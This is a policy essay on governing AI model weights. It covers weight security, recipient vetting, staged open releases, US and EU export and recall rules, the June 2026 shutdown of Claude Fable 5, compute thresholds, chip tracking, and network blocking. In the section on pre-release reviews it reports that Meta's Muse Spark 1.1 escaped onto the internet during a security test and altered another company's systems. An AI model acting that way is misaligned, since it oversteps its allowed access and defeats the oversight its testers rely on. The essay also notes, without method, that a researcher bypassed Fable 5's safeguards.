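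Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale for models with dangerous abilities, up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

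The speed limit works because the files are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB in 16-bit form, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying would take more than 18 days, which gives the company time to notice. A thief who could quantise the model to four bits first would still need more than four days.

Anthropic did not claim these controls would stop the most capable states. The companies describe their own security and publish few details that outsiders can check, so it is hard to say what level any of them has reached.

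The law requires little more than this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury. The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which exempts any model weaker than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

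### Vetting and marking recipients

Meta and Mistral had sent the LLaMA and Mistral model files to outsiders, so better server security would not have prevented the leaks. The companies could have chosen recipients more carefully, but vetting has to be extremely good to prevent a leak when there are many recipients. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 applicants, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking the model. The chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. If better vetting halved each applicant's chance, a leak would still be 92% likely. For the total to be below 10%, each applicant's chance would have to be no more than about one in 10,000.

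An application form is unlikely to achieve that. Vetting can check whether someone works at a university or has a criminal record, but the person who leaked LLaMA may have had good credentials and believed that everyone should have the model. Sending the weights to fewer people is more reliable. If each of 50 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak falls to 22%. Mistral had only a few customers, though, and an over-enthusiastic employee at one of them still leaked its model.

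Marking each recipient's copy would probably not have stopped either leak, because both companies already had a clue that could help them trace a leaker. A clear warning might have deterred the leakers, but there is no sign that Meta told applicants their download links could identify them.

Running the models only on the companies' own servers would have prevented both leaks, since no recipient would have had a file to post. But researchers could not have freely studied or altered LLaMA's weights, and Mistral's customers would have had to send their data to Mistral. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of access for vetted researchers and auditors, as one of several intermediate options that keep many of the benefits of openness with less risk.

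### Testing the version an attacker would use

A developer that plans to publish weights also has to test altered versions of the model, because an attacker will use one. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model for misuse and compared the result with other models. The fine-tuned version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in a test of practical knowledge about biological threats, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The best models were within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts.

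OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing the model could add to attackers' biological capabilities. However, open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had performed about as well, and OpenAI released the model. It makes sense to compare a model with what people can already download, because withholding it protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

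The danger threshold would be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. For example, a model whose chemistry ability is just safe enough for hosted use may be too dangerous if its weights are published, because the developer can't monitor users or close their accounts.

A developer can also try to make the published model less dangerous. Safety training works poorly because users can undo it. Making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training has often failed too, in some cases after further training on only ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data were much harder to misuse and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But an attacker can give such a model the missing information in a prompt, and researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which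 abilities.

Tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could still release it and watch for misuse. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it with the same doubts, and can't reverse the release afterwards.

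### Staged release

Staged release postpones the decision to publish a model's weights. Z.ai used it for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened hosted access to more users and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though several of them work for Z.ai.

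One framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model with ordinary precautions, should release a yellow one in stages or to selected users, and should withhold a red one. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what people could turn it into after release. If a developer learns only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework leaves the response to hosts and other organisations.

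A developer can cancel a staged release at any step before the last. Staging also gives defenders time to fix software flaws that the model could exploit, though it is unclear how many they fixed before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. By early October, someone had produced the altered version for cyberattacks that Hugging Face removed, so the stages had not prevented misuse of the published weights. The stages could have helped only by giving defenders time to fix flaws before publication.

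### The US licence for closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first American rule to treat model weights as an export. The rule created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the category covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. LLaMA's training had used less than 1% of that, and BIS thought no existing model qualified.

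A company that wanted to send such weights abroad would have needed a licence, and outside a list of allied countries BIS would normally have refused. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained or modified on American-controlled chips. Three groups of models were exempt:

- models whose weights were already published
- closed models made from published ones with limited extra training, up to 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher
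- closed models trained with less computation than the largest published one

Under the first exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to upload them for anyone in the world to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open development outside export controls. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to prevent theft and private transfers, because controlling a file that anyone can download doesn't keep it secret.

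As usual in export law, "published" meant that the public could get something without restrictions on passing it on. Meta's gated release of LLaMA would probably not have qualified, since the licence restricted sharing. A leaked model is harder to classify, because anyone can download it but its owner has not lifted the restrictions.

The Trump administration never enforced the rule. BIS had given exporters 120 days to comply, until the middle of May 2025, and that month the administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The text remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

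### Shutdown in California and recall in the EU

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. The bill defined this as stopping the training of the model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

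The shutdown duty would not have covered a leaked copy on a stranger's computer. Developers of open models had worried that the bill would make them responsible for copies they could not reach, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had amended it to make clear that it did not. Developers could therefore have complied with the duty, but it would not have helped against a leak. The bill's requirement that developers protect their models from unauthorised access would have been more useful. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out large and expensive models without considering how people used them.

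The EU AI Act goes further on paper, because Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for models. Recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal is any measure meant to stop further supply. A measure can meet either definition without succeeding. If the Commission applied these definitions to models, the provider of an open-weight model might comply by deleting its own upload, asking hosts to delete their copies and urging users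 to stop using the model, even if thousands of copies stayed in use.

The Commission would also have to deal with derivatives separately. A company that significantly changes a model becomes the provider of the new version, as Tse and colleagues point out, so a request to Meta would not bind a company that had rebuilt one of Meta's models. Under the same article, the Commission could end use of a hosted model throughout Europe within hours, or stop a planned open release if it acted before the upload.

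### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government soon showed how quickly it could switch off a hosted model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), it was essentially Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities, with safeguards added for public use. An Amazon researcher found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning on to the government (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

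At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said that the same trick worked on models that had been on sale for months.

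The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits awkwardly with a worldwide restriction, which also cut off users such as hospitals in Canada.

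Treating access to a hosted model as an export was also new. A user in Paris who asks Fable a question gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The restriction on foreign nationals inside the United States had more precedent, since American law has long treated giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". But Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had usually exempted new technologies from this rule to avoid hurting American businesses.

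On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, its official journal. Because the controls ended so soon, nobody had much reason to keep disputing their legality.

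The order worked in the narrow sense that nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable for 19 days, and the version that came back had better protection. But it legally restricted only foreigners, and in practice it shut everyone out. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on the Tuesday, the same letter on the Friday could only have stopped it from distributing more copies.

### Z.ai's release the next day

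On 13 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It advertised that any business, anywhere, could download and run the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, called the timing a deliberate response to the American order. Z.ai may well have chosen the date and the advertising with Fable in mind, but it can't have trained the model that quickly, so the order is not why GLM-5.2 exists.

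American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release and about as good overall as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. So it was not a full replacement for Fable, and the order did keep some abilities from foreign users for a few weeks. But many customers may be better off with a slightly weaker model that no government can switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and companies learned from the shutdown not to depend on American AI. They cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. This growth is weak evidence of the shutdown's effect, because most of it came before the order and OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily.

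Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are published, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The events of June fit this view. Commerce could reach Fable because one American company ran it on machines it controlled. Nobody, not even Z.ai, had that kind of control over GLM-5.2. An American export rule could have applied to the weights of a similar American model before publication, although the 2025 rule deliberately let developers decide whether to publish.

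### Reviews before an open release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that this is a mistake. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the new model from the tests that Muse Spark 1.1 needed.

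MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open weights, but he would make the review mandatory and prohibit models that fail it. Critics reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this is not very convincing because the provider of a closed model can notice and respond. A better answer is that the review should test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the result still applies after an attacker removes them.

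A mandatory review would be a form of licensing and might face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Export licences for open models would require developers to check who their users were, which Just Security argued would destroy the core of open access. A review that ends before publication avoids the need for these checks, because a model that passes can go to anyone.

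The hardest objection is that developers outside American jurisdiction could still release their models. If Washington stopped Meta from publishing a model, people could download a Chinese one instead. Another Just Security article warned that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The International Center for Law & Economics also favours a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely.

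MacCarthy replies that users would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get a banned model or a cloud company to run it, and American law can reach both. This argument is reasonable for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but much weaker for smaller ones, as the LLaMA torrent showed. He concedes that foreign companies and data centres are the real difficulty. He would make access to the American market depend on passing the review and seek an agreement with China on a few shared dangers. Market access would be a strong incentive for a company that sells to American customers, but a developer that gives its weights away may have few American sales to lose.

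Chinese developers do, however, answer to their own government. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had gone through the security assessment and registration that China requires before a service opens to the public. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its export control list. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, before the rules were final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

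Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interpreted the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, not that it was about to. If Beijing can, the American objection to acting alone would be somewhat weaker, because both governments could hold back a model they considered too dangerous. But the registration duty applies to companies that sell a technology abroad, license it to foreigners or come under foreign control, and it is not yet clear whether it would cover uploading weights for anyone to download.

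## Control through hardware, hosts and networks

Rules for developers do little about a foreign company that ignores them or a model that people have already downloaded. But training or running a model takes computers, and most people depend on companies for chips, downloads and internet access, so a government can regulate those companies. It can delay or prevent future models by controlling the hardware used for training. To limit the use of copies already in circulation, it would have to control the hardware that runs models, which is far more widespread.

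### Chips for training

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 advanced chips, but a few are enough to run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Only a handful of companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these companies can follow new chips from the factory to the buyer.

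The US government already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap by giving the Commerce Department a say over whom foreign data centres may serve. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

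*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations (additions and multiplications) per second, about 40% of its maximum, 750 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. That is almost five times what Meta needed to train the largest LLaMA model, so the rule still allows substantial training.

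The rule may already be slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but an unnamed source told Reuters the restrictions could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to foreign data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported both claims. They are hard to check, and GLM-5.5 may have been late for other reasons too. Chinese developers can also switch to Huawei's chips, although Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China still struggled to supply enough computing power for training.

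American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such measures to affect smaller updates first, and limits on computing power to affect the next generation of models. Neither affects GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, because people already have the weights.

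### Why a training threshold has to fall

Some proposals would limit training itself, by requiring permission for training runs above a set number of operations or banning them. The Biden administration's rule on exporting weights used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a threshold meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability has to fall at the same rate.

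If the computation needed falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years (3 × 3 × 3), so a threshold of 10^26 must drop to about 4 × 10^24. If the computation falls sixfold a year, the threshold must drop to about 5 × 10^23 over the same period. The table also shows how many H100s could reach each threshold in 100 days at the speed assumed above.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Threshold after three years | H100s that reach it in 100 days |
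|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,100 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| Tenfold | 10^23 | 30 |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10^20 | 1, in 23 days |

A threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only a few of the richest companies. At 4.6 × 10^23, it would cover any new model trained with as much computation as the largest LLaMA, which took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations (six for each of 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens). A start-up or a well-funded university group could own the 130 chips. At 10^23, the threshold would cover a training run the size of GPT-3's in 2020, and at the lowest figure in the table it would cover a run that a single chip could finish in three weeks.

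Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the figure at 2.1-fold for 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. Barnett also works at MIRI, which has published proposals for halting advanced AI development. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author says this guess might change from one day to the next.

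The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep their training computation secret, which leaves researchers with few models to compare and can produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one method would show a 5^12-fold improvement (about 240 million-fold) in a year. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Epoch AI's author suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including answers from stronger models, rather than better algorithms.

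*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers some hope to supporters of thresholds because it attributes most of the improvement to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, someone with 30 chips has gained less than the headline rates suggest, and the threshold would not have to fall as fast. But this finding rests on small experiments, whose results the researchers extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger. Distillation also especially helps small developers. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of its training computation.

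A limit on hardware could slow improvements in algorithms, since researchers need chips to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) discusses caps as low as five H100s per researcher or company. If past trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will come from a group with about 1,000 H100s. A strict cap might therefore delay when small groups can train dangerous models, but it would also stop much ordinary research.

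Regulators can also face pressure to raise thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise this to 10^26. A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more computation. Regulators therefore have to raise it if they want to supervise only the most advanced models, although catching models with a particular ability requires lowering it.

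A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites may fail to identify data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and only the first row of the table is above that. They cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres of only 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could do better. Even so, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking how much computation a developer used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

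Monitoring might have to cover even small groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international authority monitor training runs above 10^22 operations, which eight H100s could complete in about five weeks. It would also prohibit using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. That would prevent major retraining of a leaked model, but most fine-tuning by hobbyists takes far fewer operations.

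### What it takes to run a copy

Running a copy depends mainly on having enough memory. At one byte per parameter, the largest LLaMA model takes up 65 GB, so in 2023 it could run on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB. Leading open-weight models have grown since. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, needs about 1,050 GB at one byte each. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 GB each, hold 1,128 GB, which leaves about 78 GB for the intermediate results the model stores while it answers.

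Such chips usually come eight to a server, which is far too expensive for most hobbyists but affordable for a medium-sized company or a criminal group. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. If a government exempted clusters of that size from monitoring, people could run the whole model on one.

Quantisation reduces the requirement further. At four bits per parameter, the weights shrink to 525 GB. They would fit on four H200s, though five is more realistic once scaling factors and intermediate results are included. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may not mind the small loss of quality.

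Many recent models can also run without data-centre chips because they use only part of their weights for each token. Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 250 GB, which fits in the ordinary memory of a large workstation, and the processor reads about 11.5 GB for each token. If the memory delivers 200 GB per second, the model can produce at most 17 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Controls on specialised AI chips would not apply to such a machine. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards out of their analysis.

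People can also rent the hardware. At $3 per chip per hour, for example, $1,000 would rent eight chips for more than 40 hours. The rental company knows who paid and could refuse to serve an anonymous customer, but it usually can't tell from the payment and the workload alone whether a customer is running a leaked model. The November rule will rarely help, because its limit of 750 chips is enough to run more than 90 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

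Over time, smaller models catch up with larger ones. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although GPT-3 had more than eight times as many parameters. At four bits per parameter, gpt-oss-20b takes up little more than 10 GB and runs on a good gaming computer. A government that set its limit by the memory needed for today's most capable models would probably have to keep lowering it, until it was monitoring people who own gaming computers.

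Hardware limits how much people can do with a leaked model. One server can run the model for an attacker who needs a single piece of malicious code, but someone who wants thousands of copies working at once needs hundreds or thousands of chips. Controls on large clusters could therefore limit mass fraud or a large automated hacking campaign. They would do little against an attack that depends on a few good answers, such as advice on making a biological weapon.

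Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because once such a model is public it may be practically impossible to stop people from running it. His comparison of the two tasks is convincing, but it does not establish how likely such models are or whether the danger justifies monitoring everyone who trains large models.

### Tracking and limiting chips

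Chips could help enforce these rules by reporting their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft would allow inspections, written assurances from companies or "pings", in which the chip signals its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In one possible design, the chip replies to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

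The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reported that on 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The announcement makes the claim that tracking might be infeasible much less believable.

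In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act targets chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

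Tracking would reveal that a chip had moved to China but could not switch it off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check that it had a valid licence before going online. Koopmanschap and Barten found similar ideas in several treaty proposals. With "offline licensing", for instance, a chip would stop after a certain amount of work until its owner entered a new code from the licensing authority. Other proposals would add a remote kill switch or limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that people could not easily combine thousands of them for training.

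A chip licence does not control which model the chip runs. To stop people from using a leaked model, the chip would have to recognise it, including altered versions, or run only models on an approved list. Barnett mentions approved lists as an option if a catastrophically dangerous model exists. Every fine-tuned or quantised model would then need approval, and a researcher might have to wait for permission after each experiment. Millions of chips already in use would lack this feature, so the feature would take years to have much effect even if people could not disable it.

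These measures monitor data centres and chip buyers, the great majority of whom have no leaked or prohibited model. They give power to the Commerce Department and to Nvidia, which can see where its customers keep their chips. Whoever issued the codes for a kill switch or licensing system could also shut down a hospital's or a foreign government's computers. Other countries saw in June how quickly Washington could cut off a hosted model, and might well avoid chips that gave it the same power over their computers. A hacker who stole the issuer's signing key could issue false licences or, depending on the design, disable chips around the world.

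Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to track, but universities and small companies would depend on a few cloud providers, which would decide whom to accept and on what terms.

### Hosts and their customers

Hosts fall between the developer and the user. A host that runs models for customers has much more control than one that only stores weights for download, because it can close accounts and may be able to monitor requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. It also recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

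Host liability would make companies legally responsible for certain harms from the models they run or distribute. A cloud company facing large damages would have a strong reason to test models and check customers, or to refuse a risky model. Large companies can afford the lawyers and tests, but a small host might have to close. Liability would not affect someone with enough hardware to run a model at home, provided they could still get the files.

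The strictness of the rule would also affect which hosts people used. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that Washington would create just enough legal risk to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models. He warned against scaring off the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers" (The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). Ball's employer would gain customers if businesses gave up Chinese models, but his warning is sensible, since a careless or foreign host would probably keep fewer records and cooperate less with the police.

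### Washington's options against Chinese open-weight models

The US government considered several such measures in 2025 and 2026. Its concerns included hidden flaws in Chinese models, American dependence on them and the alleged copying of American research. Not all of these concerns are about misuse, and some apply even to a model that works as its developer intended.

In 2025, the Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains, but officials who feared slowing American innovation got them dropped. Security agencies discussed a public warning, and the White House discussed an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability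 for any problems. Hindustan Times, citing Axios, described these plans in July 2026, after the success of Kimi K3 had revived interest in them.

An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Hindustan Times reported that American companies would probably need a licence to use a listed laboratory's technology. This is doubtful for weights that are already public, because the list mainly restricts what listed companies can buy from others. A listing could make it harder for DeepSeek to get chips and might deter American customers, but it would not clearly forbid them to run a model they had already downloaded.

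In November, the government did add Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to the list. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reported that the government would normally refuse Megaspeed a licence to buy advanced American chips. The government was willing to list a suspected chip smuggler while it still hesitated to list model developers.

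Congress has gone further, but only for the government's own computers. The defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks a general ban on downloads might be unlawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. Hawley's import ban would have been an exception, but it never became law.

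Two proposals from 2026 would extend the purchasing rules. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, with a few exceptions. The Senate's version of the next defence bill would make the Pentagon stop using models from ten Chinese developers, along with any models substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging (CTB with Zhou Zhou). The government can enforce such a rule without finding every derivative, by making suppliers declare which models they use and cancelling the contract of any that lie. But a supplier may not know every model that a merged model derives from, and so might avoid open-weight models altogether.

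The administration was also considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report that Hindustan Times carried in November. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The company said it mostly used American models and ran the Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which kept the data separate. Disclosure would embarrass companies but would not prohibit them from using the models. It would also reveal nothing about use by private individuals or criminals, because they would not post notices.

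| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers to listed Chinese developers | A panel approved listings, but the administration held off |
| Host liability | American companies that host Chinese models | Discussed, not adopted |
| Security warning | Nobody directly | Discussed |
| Supply-chain rules | American users of Chinese open models | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
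| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | The Pentagon | Law since December 2025 |
| Wider purchasing bans | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Proposed in Congress |
| Public disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |

Reuters wrote in November that US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. American businesses could still use those companies' models, and in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model.

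Informal pressure can still affect which models companies use. Two House committee chairmen wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. A company that sells to the government may drop a model just to avoid such letters. Such pressure lets officials influence companies without the public consultation or court review that a formal rule would bring. It also helps American companies that sell closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the largest of them of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors.

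### Blocking the files on the network

If a court ordered internet providers to block a website hosting the weights, they could refuse to look up its address or to connect to it. This would stop many casual users, but others could bypass it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. Blocking all of Hugging Face to stop access to one model would also cut off millions of lawful ones.

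A torrent is harder to block because it has no central site. The link contains a hash that identifies the files, and the user's software can find copies by querying other users' computers. A provider could block the pages that publish the link, but people can send it in a private message. It could also look for requests that contain the hash, but encryption can hide them, and altered copies would have a different hash. Blocking BitTorrent altogether would also block lawful releases such as Mistral's Mixtral, and people would move to other ways of sharing files.

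An internet provider that sees only the volume of encrypted traffic can't tell a model download from other large transfers. Downloading 1,050 GB at 100 megabits per second takes more than 23 hours, but people also transfer huge amounts of data when they back up computers or watch films. Someone downloading a model can also spread the transfer over several weeks.

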